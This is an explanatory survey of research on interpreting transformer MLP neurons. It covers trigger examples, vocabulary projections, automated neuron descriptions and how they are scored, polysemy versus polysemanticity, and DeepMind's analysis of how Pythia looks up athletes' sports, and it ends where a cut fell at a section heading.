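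To check this trend without annotators, Geva and colleagues took 100 neurons from each layer and removed one token from each neuron's top 50 trigger examples. Removing the last token changed the activation more than removing the first, but removing the last token had less effect in the upper layers. Some of the effect is expected because the vector at each position starts out as the embedding of the token there, so without the last token, the neuron receives the previous position's vector instead. The smaller effect in the upper layers is more informative, because it suggests that neurons there respond to something both vectors encode, such as the topic.

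The paper's list of all 25 trigger examples for one neuron, number 895 in layer 5, helps show what a "pattern" is. Of the 25 prefixes, 21 end with the word "press", which the annotator recorded as a shallow pattern. In some of them "press" is a verb, as in pressing a button. In others it means the news media, and in one it is a wrestling move. The annotator also recorded a semantic pattern, "Press/news related", for four prefixes, three of which also end with "press". Three prefixes fit neither pattern. Two of these end with "switched", but a pattern needs at least three prefixes.

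The neuron seems to match the word form "press" rather than a meaning, so the label "news media" would be wrong for many of its strongest activations. The example also shows how much depended on one person's judgement. The annotator counted a prefix about staff who "told gaming press" something only as ending with "press", but counted "Groening told the press" as news-related too. Each neuron had a single annotator, so the study did not measure how often two people would agree.

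### From output vectors to the next word

Geva and colleagues also conjectured that a neuron's output vector represents the words likely to follow its pattern. To test this, they used the vocabulary projection, which multiplies the output vector by the matrix the model uses for its final predictions and gives a score for every token. A positive activation scales the output vector without changing the order of these scores, so each neuron has one fixed ranking of tokens.

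They then checked how often the top token in this ranking was the actual next word in the neuron's strongest trigger example. This almost never happened in layers 1 to 10, but the rate rose from layer 11, reaching at most 3.5%. A token picked at random from the vocabulary of about 270,000 would match 0.0004% of the time.

That comparison makes the result look stronger than it is. "The" makes up roughly one word in twenty of ordinary English, so an output vector that promoted only "the" could match more often than 3.5%. Pairing each output vector with the trigger example of a different neuron would have been more informative. But the matches that the paper shows are often specific words. For neuron 881 in layer 15, the top token is "part", which is the next word in 92% of its top 50 trigger examples, as in "owing in large part". For neuron 3186 in layer 12, the top token is "jail", which is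 the next word in only 4% of its top 50.

These examples come from a favourable selection. Geva and colleagues picked the 100 output vectors that gave the highest probability to their top token, 97 of them from layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, at least one of the top 50 trigger examples continued with the predicted token. A template's pattern is therefore linked to the next word for some neurons in the upper layers, but far from all. Geva and colleagues suggested that the lower layers may represent words differently, in which case the final prediction matrix is unsuitable for reading their output vectors.

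### Hundreds of active neurons

Many neurons in a layer of this model are active at once, so a single neuron's prediction matters less than it would if few were. On 4,000 prefixes from text that the model had not trained on, typically 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons (about 410 to 2,050) had a positive activation, and all of them added their output vectors to the same sum. The number of active neurons fell towards layer 10, where semantic patterns begin to outnumber shallow ones.

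The token with the highest score in the sum is often not the top token of any single neuron. Suppose three equally active neurons give a score of 3 to "cat", "dog" and "cow" respectively, and each also gives "horse" a score of 2. The total for "horse" is 6, against 3 for each of the others, although no neuron ranks "horse" first.

In every layer, the top token of the layer's summed output did not match the top token of any single neuron for at least about 68% of the prefixes. When at least one neuron did match, the predicted token was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time, and the prefix was shorter than five tokens 43% of the time. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual neurons may store very common continuations, and that other predictions need many neurons together.

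The model then adds the layer's output to the residual stream, which usually leaves the top prediction unchanged. When the top prediction does change, it rarely becomes the MLP layer's own top token. More often, it becomes a compromise token that ranked first in neither the layer's output nor the stream before the addition. Geva and colleagues conjectured that MLP layers might work by ruling out the current top prediction so that another candidate takes its place.

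### Output vectors that promote concepts

Two years later, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) returned to the output vectors in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They asked whether an output vector's highest-ranked words have something in common, a looser question than the earlier one of whether the vector predicts one particular word.

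The idea follows from how the model turns scores into probabilities. If E_t is the vector that the model uses to score token t, then a neuron with activation a and output vector v multiplies the probability of t by

e^(a · (E_t · v))

before the model rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. With an activation of 2 and a dot product of 0.5, the factor is e, or about 2.7. A neuron whose output vector has positive dot products with "coffee", "tea" and "soda" makes all three more likely whenever it is active. (This ignores the normalization before the final prediction, and it measures the neuron's direct effect only, since later layers also respond to what it adds.)

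The annotators looked at the 30 highest-ranked tokens for each of 10 output vectors per layer and recorded any pattern that covered at least four of those tokens. They did this for the same 16-layer model and for the smallest GPT-2, a 12-layer model from OpenAI. This time the study included a control set of random vectors with the same average and spread as the real ones.

| Model | Top tokens that fit a concept, real output vectors | Top tokens that fit a concept, random vectors | Concepts per real output vector |
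|---|---|---|---|
| 16-layer model | 55.1% | 22.7% | 1.5 |
| GPT-2 | 37% | 16% | 1.1 |

One output vector in GPT-2 promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi", and another promotes "which", "whose", "whom" and "who". In the 16-layer model, the random vectors yielded only groups of names, with no semantic or grammatical concepts. The annotators found concepts in every layer, whereas the 2020 study had seen little connection between output vectors and next words below layer 11. They probably missed some concepts, because they had to judge lists of rare words and word fragments without context.

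The whole layer's output was harder to interpret than single output vectors. With common words and punctuation excluded, 19.7% of the layer's top tokens fitted a concept in the 16-layer model, compared with 55.1% for single output vectors. Summing hundreds of vectors seems to make it hard to see what each one promotes, which is a good reason to study neurons separately.

The 2022 study also revised the veto conjecture. Geva and colleagues looked at the ten most influential neurons in each layer of a larger, 24-layer GPT-2. When a token rose to first place and stayed there, the highest score it received from any of these neurons averaged 8.5, and the lowest averaged −4.9. When a token lost first place, the highest and lowest scores averaged 4.0 and −3.6, and the average over all ten neurons was close to zero. A token usually loses first place because neurons raise the scores of other tokens,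 not because they lower its own. In the last few layers, however, a small group of output vectors sometimes lowers the leading token's score sharply.

If output vectors promote concepts, switching on their neurons should change what the model writes. The same study picked ten GPT-2 neurons whose output vectors promote words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at 3. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. This is causal evidence only about output vectors, because the researchers set the activations themselves instead of letting the templates determine them. The experiment doesn't show when these neurons would normally switch on.

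### How much the top 25 can show

The 2020 study found 3.6 patterns per neuron, which already casts doubt on the idea that one row matches one concept. That number overstates the problem where patterns overlap, as the two patterns of the "press" neuron do. The lower figure of 1.5 concepts per output vector isn't directly comparable, because it comes from lists of words rather than texts and from a stricter minimum. But the study doesn't show that a single description would cover a typical neuron's trigger examples, and between a fifth and a third of those examples fit no pattern.

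A more basic worry is that people might find patterns in the top texts of any vector, including a meaningless one. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested this with BERT, a language model from Google. They ranked sentences by single coordinates of BERT's final vector, and also by random directions. Two annotators looked at the top ten sentences each time, and both of them found a pattern for:

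- 20 of 25 coordinates (80%)
- 27 of 33 random directions (82%)
- 4 of 29 sets of sentences drawn at random (14%)

The last figure supports the assumption that randomly drawn texts rarely share a pattern. The other two show that a pattern among the top texts is poor evidence that a direction represents anything in the model. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the fact that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from the same cluster.

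The result does not carry over directly to MLP neurons. The coordinates that Bolukbasi and colleagues call neurons belong to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so it is unsurprising that they did no better than random directions. Hidden neurons might do better because they have their own nonlinearity. Testing this would require replacing the rows of W_in with random vectors and giving annotators the resulting trigger examples. The 2020 study had no such control, so its finding that every neuron has a pattern is weaker evidence than it looks.

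The choice of corpus also affects which patterns appear. For coordinate 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with a date, and those from novels showed a third pattern. Across four datasets, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes these differences to subtle polysemanticity, in which a unit responds to several concepts and each corpus brings out a different one. Geva and colleagues took all their trigger examples from one corpus, Wikipedia.

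This problem may affect some neurons less. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one particular next token, and argues that they are likely to behave more consistently than neurons in general. The top examples for these neurons came from at least two parts of the Pile, a deliberately varied corpus. The paper leaves activations below the maximum range to future work.

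Nearly all of a neuron's activations are these lower ones. If at least 10% of a layer's neurons are active on a typical token, its average neuron is active on at least 10% of tokens. In a corpus of 100 million tokens, that is at least 10 million activations, and the annotators saw the top 25. A neuron could reach its highest values on time ranges but activate mostly at moderate values on texts unrelated to time. It would add its output vector on those texts too. The method also can't show how many time ranges fail to activate the neuron, because it starts from the neuron and not from the concept.

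### What later studies kept and changed

Researchers still use the key-value description. *MemoryLLM* (2026), for example, describes the first matrix as a detector of patterns and the second as a source of information for the residual stream. Researchers have also kept the trigger-example method, though many now have a language model write the descriptions instead of a graduate student. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the original neurons with features from a separately trained network.

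Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, applied the key-value view to models that process speech, and started from the concept instead of the neuron. They took recordings with a label for the sound in each short frame, and measured how often each neuron was among the 1% most active when a given sound was present, which a neuron's top 25 texts can't show. They then looked for neurons that were active for most sounds from speakers of one gender but not of the other. In a model trained to identify speakers, setting the output vectors of the "female" neurons to zero raised the error rate by 18.6 percentage points for women and 4.1 for men. Doing the same with the "male" neurons raised it by 22.4 points for men and 2.2 for women. The model therefore uses the neurons found with these labels, although some neurons respond to more than one property,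 such as gender and pitch.

Some templates respond to a token's position rather than to anything in the text. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) reports such neurons, including some that never activate beyond the first few positions. An annotator who reads only the trigger examples could easily mistake one of these for a neuron that detects the way sentences begin. The paper also finds that larger models have more neurons specialized for particular words and short phrases, which suggests that results from a 247-million-parameter model may understate how specific templates can become.

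It is also unclear how much of a pattern belongs to the template itself. Neuron 1935 in layer 16 of the 2020 model has trigger examples about television shows, but 15 earlier layers and an attention layer have already processed the text by that point. Its row may only pick out a "television" direction that those layers wrote into the residual stream. *MemoryLLM* describes it as unclear whether one can separate the computation of MLP layers from these intermediate activations without making a model much harder to train. It instead trains the MLP layers directly on token embeddings, without context. A neuron's activation then depends only on the current token, so a researcher can compute it for every token in the vocabulary instead of sampling texts.

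## Letting a language model describe every neuron

In their 2020 study, Geva and colleagues had people read the trigger examples of 160 neurons. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, has 307,200 neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) described all of them by using GPT-4, a much larger model, in place of human annotators. They also used GPT-4 to score how well each description predicts its neuron's activity, which the 2020 study had not done.

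### From trigger examples to a score

The university course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) explain how Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe each neuron in GPT-2 XL. They ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and, for each neuron, kept the 20 that activated it most strongly. They then showed GPT-4 these texts, along with the neuron's activation at every token, and asked for a short description of what the neuron responds to.

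A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then received the description and some test texts, but not the neuron's activations. It predicted the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones.

Bills and colleagues also had a stricter test, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL is running:

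ablation score = 1 − (change in predictions with simulated activations) / (change in predictions with the average activation)

A score of 1 means the simulated activations leave the model's predictions unchanged, and a score of 0 means they do no better than fixing the neuron at its average. This test takes a lot of compute, so the project mostly relied on correlation, which seemed a reasonable substitute.

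### A score for five tokens

Suppose a neuron responds to rivers and, more weakly, to floods. The test text is "the river flooded the valley", and we compare two descriptions:

| | the | river | flooded | the | valley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated from "rivers" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated from "natural landscape" | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

To find the correlation, we subtract each row's average from its entries, multiply the two rows entry by entry and add up the products. We then divide by the square root of the product of the two rows' sums of squares. For "rivers" this gives

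60 / √(80 · 48) = 0.97

and for "natural landscape" it gives

40 / √(100 · 48) = 0.58

Correlation ignores scale, so predictions of (0, 4, 1, 0, 0) would score exactly 1. This is sensible because the size of a neuron's activations is partly arbitrary.

Now replace "valley" with "town", and suppose that the neuron still doesn't respond to the last word. Neither description would lead the simulator to predict an activation for "town". "Rivers" still scores 0.97, and "natural landscape" now does too. A broad description scores lower only if the test texts include words that fit the description but don't activate the neuron.

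### Scores for GPT-2 XL

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the average score as 0.151. OpenAI's shorter account of the project, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts the number at about 1,700, or one neuron in 180. OpenAI adds that most of these high-scoring neurons are not very interesting, and that GPT-4 failed to understand many interesting ones.

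A low score can mean that GPT-4 wrote a poor description or that no short description fits the neuron. There is some evidence for both. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, and GPT-4's descriptions improved when Bills and colleagues asked it to think of counterexamples and revise. But scores also fell in later layers and in larger models, where neurons may do more complicated things.

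Bills and colleagues also searched for directions across many neurons that are easier to describe than single neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction to fit the description better, and repeated these steps. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Some directions can therefore be described well, but the search selects directions that are easy to describe, so it doesn't show that the model itself uses them.

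### Descriptions that are too broad

Huang and colleagues checked 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron and checked whether those words fit the description.

On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the phrases that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the phrases that activated a neuron fitted its description. A neuron that GPT-4 described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". A "colour" neuron responded to violet and pink but not to magenta, and was also active in a sentence about opening a bakery. Among these 300 neurons, a higher score from GPT-4 did not mean a more accurate description. Huang and colleagues treated any activation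 above zero as a response, so a faint activation on the bakery sentence counted as much as a strong one on pink. Some of the descriptions may be more accurate when only strong activations are considered.

The high scores came from the choice of test texts. Each description was up against only ten, five from the neuron's strongest activations and five at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the description "years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about half of what it covers. The score can reveal this only if one of the five random texts contains "2001", which has a probability of

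1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

where p is the share of texts in the corpus that contain it. If one text in a thousand does, the test misses the error about 99.5% of the time.

Huang and colleagues solved this problem by building test texts from the description instead of waiting for relevant ones to turn up by chance. With this method, half of the test phrases for the imaginary neuron would contain "2001". They also tested whether the neurons affected the model's behaviour as their descriptions implied, and found little or no evidence of this.

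### Half a million neurons in Llama

By 2024, Choi and colleagues at Transluce, an interpretability startup, could describe all 458,752 MLP neurons in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This model has gated MLPs, so a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as positive, and they described the two cases separately. One neuron's most negative activations came on texts about the Pacific Northwest, and several of its most positive came on texts with phrases like "east coast".

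Their main improvement was to generate 25 descriptions for each case and keep the highest-scoring one. They also trained a small model to be the simulator, which made it affordable to score so many candidates. The whole project cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

Choi and colleagues compared these descriptions with ones written by a human expert on their team for 100 neurons. The automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and the expert's scored 0.55. The expert could see the simulator's scores and revise, but tried only about three descriptions per neuron, so part of the gap may come from the number of attempts.

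The 0.61 is not directly comparable with the 0.151 for GPT-2 XL, because the two projects used different simulators and texts and described different models. The simulator alone makes a large difference. When Choi and colleagues scored the same descriptions with a larger model that they had not trained for the task, the averages fell to 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. They also acknowledge that a trained simulator may learn to make good predictions from wording that a person would find unhelpful.

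### Activations below the maximum

Choi and colleagues tested each description on 20 texts with very high activations and five random ones. A good score therefore means the description fits the neuron's strongest activations, which are a tiny fraction of the total. They found "bible" neurons that were also active on texts unrelated to the Bible. They also found that neurons that strongly influenced a particular output often had activations below the range the descriptions cover. A user who looks up such a neuron to explain the output may get a description that is accurate for other texts but wrong for this one.

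Sampling texts from the whole range of activations addresses this problem. Neuronpedia, a website that collects descriptions of neurons and features, lists a score by the research group EleutherAI that works this way. A model is given texts from different levels of activation, with some tokens highlighted, and judges whether the description fits the highlighted tokens. A description that fits only the top activations should do badly on texts with lower ones.

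### Patterns that belong to the corpus

Even a description that fits every activation in one corpus can fail in another. Bolukbasi and colleagues found this for the coordinates of BERT's final vector and called it an interpretability illusion. They concluded that it happens partly because sentences from Quora, Wikipedia and novels form separate clusters in BERT's vector space.

They also counted how often particular words occurred as a coordinate's value increased. The word's frequency rose or fell steadily for 23% to 30% of word-coordinate pairs, depending on the corpus. Only about 6% of pairs showed the same trend in both the novels and a set of Wikipedia passages. Some coordinates therefore track a concept across different kinds of text, but many more seem to do so only within one corpus.

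Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Choi and colleagues combined a million chatbot conversations with a large sample of web pages, which makes it less likely that a description reflects one narrow source. But pooling texts can hide behavior that testing each dataset separately could reveal. If a neuron activates most strongly on computer code, code can make up all 20 of its trigger examples, and the description will leave out whatever the neuron does in ordinary prose.

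### Several descriptions for one neuron

These projects gave each neuron a single description, or one for each sign of its activation. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, its description must either leave some out or become vague enough to cover them all. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduces a method that gives every neuron five descriptions. It collects 1,000 texts from the top 1% of the neuron's activations, sorts them into five clusters, and has a language model describe each cluster.

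The PRISM team examined neuron 3815 in layer 47, the last layer of GPT-2 XL. The OpenAI project had labelled it as possibly monosemantic, meaning it might respond to only one concept. PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns. These differ enough to cast doubt on the OpenAI label. But they are also vague, and PRISM chooses texts by their average activation over up to 512 tokens, so a description such as "personal experiences" may describe the kind of text in which the neuron is often active rather than the words that activate it.

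PRISM always produces five descriptions of a neuron, however many concepts the neuron responds to. To estimate whether the descriptions reflect one concept or several, it measures how similar they are. For one neuron, nearly all of them mentioned units of time, which suggests that it responds to a single concept.

To test a description, the PRISM team had a language model write texts that fit it, and compared the neuron's activations on these with its activations on ordinary texts. They report the AUC, the probability that a text of the first kind activates the neuron more than one of the second kind. If the fitting texts have activations of 2 and 4 and the ordinary ones 1 and 3, the fitting text wins in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A useless description would get about 0.5. The results for GPT-2 XL were:

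| Descriptions | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| PRISM's descriptions of other neurons, reassigned at random | 0.65 | 0.52 |

OpenAI's single descriptions had an AUC of 0.64. PRISM's best description scores far higher, but choosing the best of five inflates the score, since the best of five random descriptions reaches 0.65. On average, a PRISM description is about as good as one of OpenAI's, but one of the five usually fits well. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best description had an AUC of 0.71 and the average was 0.52, so most descriptions were little better than chance.

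*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of descriptions vary. GPT-4o writes several broad descriptions of a neuron's trigger examples, then splits them into single conditions, such as "activates at the start of a comment in code". The system groups similar conditions, picks one from each group, and rewrites it up to five times to raise its simulation score. In three current models, rewriting raised the average score in each layer tested by 0.05 to 0.10. In layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, it rose from 0.52 to 0.62. The paper mainly compares the system with a version that skips the rewriting step, so these numbers don't show how much splitting the descriptions helps.

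The system found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Liu and colleagues chose the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may respond to more things than most neurons do. The count also depends on how GPT-4o words its descriptions, because the system groups those descriptions rather than the texts that activate the neuron. For neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama, the six final descriptions include "#" at the start of a Python comment, the first character of a comment line, faulty code and unfinished code. These overlap too much to be separate meanings. The grouping also dropped one of GPT-4o's original ideas, that the neuron responds to words like "calculate".

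Splitting can even make a good description worse. Neuron 12085 in the same layer activates on Corvallis, Fort Collins, Auburn, Rolla, Pullman and other American towns, often in texts that mention a university. An earlier method described it as responding to particular US city names, often near the name of a university. NeuronScope replaced this with three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and any populated place in the world. The third is almost certainly too broad, and it includes the other two. "American college towns" would fit every example on the list.

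### A shared word mistaken for a shared concept

Splitting also fails when the trigger examples have different meanings but share a word, as with the "press" neuron in the 2020 study. A method that groups texts by topic could count that neuron's news, button and wrestling examples as three concepts, although the word "press" explains them all.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how common this is. They took 407 words with at least two distinct meanings and compared the MLP activations at the word in pairs of sentences:

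| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" and "bank", both for money | "bank" for money and "bank" of a river |
| Different word | "bank" and "lender" | "lender" and "riverside" |

In all nine models they tested, which had between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, the activations were more alike for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. To measure the size of the effect, they calculated

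R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

where each term is the average similarity for that kind of pair. A positive R means that sharing a word matters more than sharing a meaning. In the smallest GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last.

Some of this is unsurprising, because two occurrences of "bank" start with the same embedding and the layers then have to add the meaning from context. R is already 0.71 for GPT-2's raw embeddings. GPT-2 also processes text from left to right, so in "the bank of the river", its representation of "bank" can't use the word "river". Left-to-right processing can't be the whole explanation, because R stays positive in BERT, which uses context from both directions.

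Ait Hou and Hwa then looked for neurons in GPT-2 that respond reliably to a particular word with two meanings and less to other words. About two-thirds of these neurons had nearly the same activation for both meanings, and only 0.1% clearly distinguished them. Many neurons that look polysemantic may therefore be detectors for a single word. Ait Hou and Hwa report that when standard measures classed a neuron as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated it shared a word form. But every input in their dataset contained a word with several meanings, so the figure for ordinary text could be much lower. Correcting for word forms reclassified only 6.5% of GPT-2's supposedly polysemantic neurons in layer 6, and about 10% on average across layers. The researchers consider this a conservative estimate.

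Their most striking example of a wrong label comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that rewrites a model's activations as a larger set of features. Neuronpedia automatically describes the SAE's feature 5132 as "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". But the feature is active on 47.5% of inputs, and for 232 of the words, including "church", "kick" and "cell", its activation barely depends on the word's meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that the feature encodes word form, but this is doubtful because a feature that responds to so many unrelated words can't identify any of them.

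Simulation scoring can catch some of these mistakes. Choi and colleagues give five candidate descriptions for a Llama neuron whose trigger examples include "OBTAIN", "stabilito" and a Russian word. "Mentions of stability, reliability" scored 0.08, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The fragments occur in words with unrelated meanings, so a description based on meaning predicted the activations badly. The test is weaker when the neuron's top texts share a whole word. A simulator given the description "news media" would probably predict a high activation at "press" in most of the neuron's top texts, so the description could score well.

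Ait Hou and Hwa therefore recommend checking whether a neuron's trigger examples share a word. If they do, a researcher can compare the neuron's activations on sentences that use the word in different senses, and on sentences that express the same meaning in other words. The comparison requires sentences with labelled word senses, and Ait Hou and Hwa leave doing it without such labels as an open problem.

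## Looking up athletes' sports: more facts than neurons

Researchers who study trigger examples start with a neuron and look for what activates it. In *Fact Finding* (December 2023), Google DeepMind's interpretability team instead started with a set of facts and looked for the neurons that look them up. They traced how Pythia 2.8B, an openly available language model, gets from an athlete's name to the athlete's sport. They chose facts because they expected a model to store more of them than it has neurons, in which case most facts can't have a neuron to themselves.

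### Five layers that do the lookup

The team gave Pythia prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for about 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They ablated parts of the model to see which ones it needs for this task, and found three stages:

- Attention heads in layers 0 and 1 copy the first name to the surname's position. The vector there is then roughly the sum of a vector for "Michael" and a vector for "Jordan".
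- MLP layers 2 to 6 process this sum. After layer 6, a linear classifier can read the sport from the vector.
- Attention heads in later layers, such as head 20 in layer 16, move the sport to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

Google DeepMind treated the five layers of the middle stage as a small model that takes a summed name as input and outputs a score for each of the three sports. This model gets the sport right for 86% of the athletes in a filtered set. Nobody designed these layers or trained them for this task alone, so they show what ordinary training produces, unlike the layers that Dugan, Garcia and colleagues constructed.

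### Two hypotheses about the neurons

A summed name is awkward for a neuron that has to recognize several athletes. Suppose we want one neuron to activate for two basketball players, Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. Writing M, J, T and D for the vectors of the four names, any template w satisfies

w · (M + J) + w · (T + D) = w · (M + D) + w · (T + J)

If both dot products on the left exceed the neuron's threshold, at least one on the right must exceed it too. So the neuron also activates for "Michael Duncan" or "Tim Jordan", whatever its weights are.

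The team tested two ways around this problem. The simpler one, which they call single-step detokenization, uses many neurons that each work as an AND gate on the name, like the hand-set Michael Jordan neuron. To store more athletes than there are neurons, each neuron has to respond to several athletes. If each athlete uses two neurons, four neurons are enough for six athletes, because they form six different pairs. If each athlete uses five, 100 neurons offer more than 75 million combinations. Each neuron would respond to some wrong names, but a wrong name would rarely turn on all five of an athlete's neurons.

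The other hypothesis, hash and lookup, is that early layers hash the names and later layers look up the sport. In computing, a hash function turns each input into an output that looks random, so similar inputs no longer have similar outputs. Hashing would give Michael Jordan and Michael Smith nearly perpendicular vectors although they share a first name. If h₁ and h₂ are perpendicular unit vectors for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, the template h₁ + h₂ has a dot product of 1 with each. Its dot product with the hash of "Michael Duncan" is close to 0, which avoids the problem with the summed names.

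A layer with random weights should be decent at hashing, because hashing only has to destroy the existing structure. On this hypothesis, the early layers contain no knowledge of athletes. The team did not expect either hypothesis to be exactly true, but stated both in a strong form so that experiments could refute them.

### Evidence against single AND neurons

If each gate works directly from the two names, layers 2 to 6 don't depend on each other's results. The team tested this by replacing what one MLP layer passes to another with its average, while leaving the input to the later attention heads unchanged. Performance fell noticeably, most when they cut layer 2's connections. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because layer 2 might do something as simple as doubling every surname's vector. A later layer that relied on the doubling would then work less well after the cut,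 even though layer 2 had looked nothing up.

An AND gate for Michael Jordan should also help with every other fact the model has learned about him, because each one requires recognizing the same name. The team found nine such facts, ablated every neuron in the five layers one at a time, and measured the effect on each answer. For nearly every pair of facts, different neurons mattered. The effects were moderately correlated for only one pair, the year he entered the NBA draft and the year of one of his Olympic appearances, perhaps because both answers are years. If there are gates for Jordan, each one helps with only some of the facts.

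The most direct test asked where the AND happens. For any quantity q in the model, Google DeepMind calculated its non-linear excess, which for Michael Jordan is

q(Michael Jordan) − q(Michael, other surname) − q(other first name, Jordan) + q(neither name)

where the last three terms are averages over other names. The result is 0 if q simply adds up contributions from the two names, 1 for an AND and −1 for an OR. Compare the hand-set gate with a neuron that receives an AND from an earlier layer:

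| Input | Gate: match score | Gate: activation | Later neuron: match score | Later neuron: activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Michael Smith | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Keith Jordan | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Keith Smith | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excess | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gate's excess appears only after the ReLU. The later neuron's match score already includes the full excess, so that neuron's own nonlinearity adds nothing to it.

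For the neurons in Pythia that directly affect the later attention heads, the neuron's own nonlinearity (GELU in this model) contributed a median of about 23% of the excess. Most of the combining of the names had already happened in earlier layers. The rows of these neurons therefore match both the two name vectors and something that an earlier layer wrote, which a researcher who looked only for "Michael" and "Jordan" would miss. The team considers this strong evidence but warns that the experiment is complicated and involved many subjective choices.

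### Evidence for and against hashing

Pure hashing would leave no trace of the sport until the lookup begins. To test this, the team trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict the sport from the vectors after each layer, using 80% of the athletes for training and the other 20% for testing. Accuracy rose fairly smoothly through the supposed hashing layers, although it jumped between layers 4 and 5. The early layers evidently contain some knowledge of athletes.

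A comparison of real athletes' names with unknown combinations of the same first names and surnames led to the same conclusion. The real names produced longer output vectors, even in MLP layer 1, which the lookup doesn't need. If the early layers contained no information about athletes, they should respond to both kinds of name in the same way.

The layers do break up the sum, which supports hashing. If a layer's output were linear in the names, the outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would add up to the same vector as the outputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. On a scale from 0% for a linear output to 100% for one with no linear structure left, most of the MLP layers scored between 60% and 70%. The residual stream, which still includes the original sum, rose from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6. The support is weak, because a layer with random weights would also break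 up the linear structure.

Google DeepMind concluded that the strong form of hash and lookup is false. A weaker form, in which the early layers mostly hash but also pick up some information about the sport, fits the evidence but is very hard to refute. One experiment seemed at first to support this weaker form. The team removed from each athlete's vector everything in the span of the other athletes' vectors, about 60% of the 2,560 dimensions. A neuron that detects baseball players still did better than chance on what remained, which seemed to show that it uses information specific to each athlete.

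They later realized that the removal could be incomplete. Suppose every baseball player's vector is a shared "baseball" direction plus a lot of random noise. The span of 1,500 noisy vectors might not fully contain the shared direction, so part of it can survive the removal. The neuron may have been detecting that remainder.

### A neuron for baseball

The neuron in that experiment, number 6045 in layer 5, was the clearest one the team found. If you pick a baseball player and an athlete from another sport at random, the neuron activates more strongly for the baseball player about 89% of the time. It makes "baseball" more likely and "football" less likely through head 20 in layer 16.

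Pythia also depends on this neuron. Fixing its activation at the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, and setting it to zero raised it to 0.559. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer, so these figures correspond to typical probabilities of about 85%, 75% and 57%.

The neuron amplifies any baseball signal already in the stream, since its template has a cosine of 0.456 with its own output vector and 0.22 with the direction that promotes "baseball" through head 20. But when the team removed these directions from the template, along with the one that favours baseball over the other two sports, the neuron still ranked a baseball player above another athlete 83% of the time, so it must also respond to information that earlier layers have not yet turned into a plain baseball signal.

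Outside the list of athletes, the neuron is less specific. In news articles it activated in passages about baseball and, to some extent, about other sports such as cricket. On Wikipedia it also activated on "External" in the heading "External Links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping". The team thought the neuron probably does not represent baseball alone, but did not investigate this closely. Its row separates baseball players from other athletes well, but this is easier than separating baseball from every other topic.

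### How much of a lookup there is to understand

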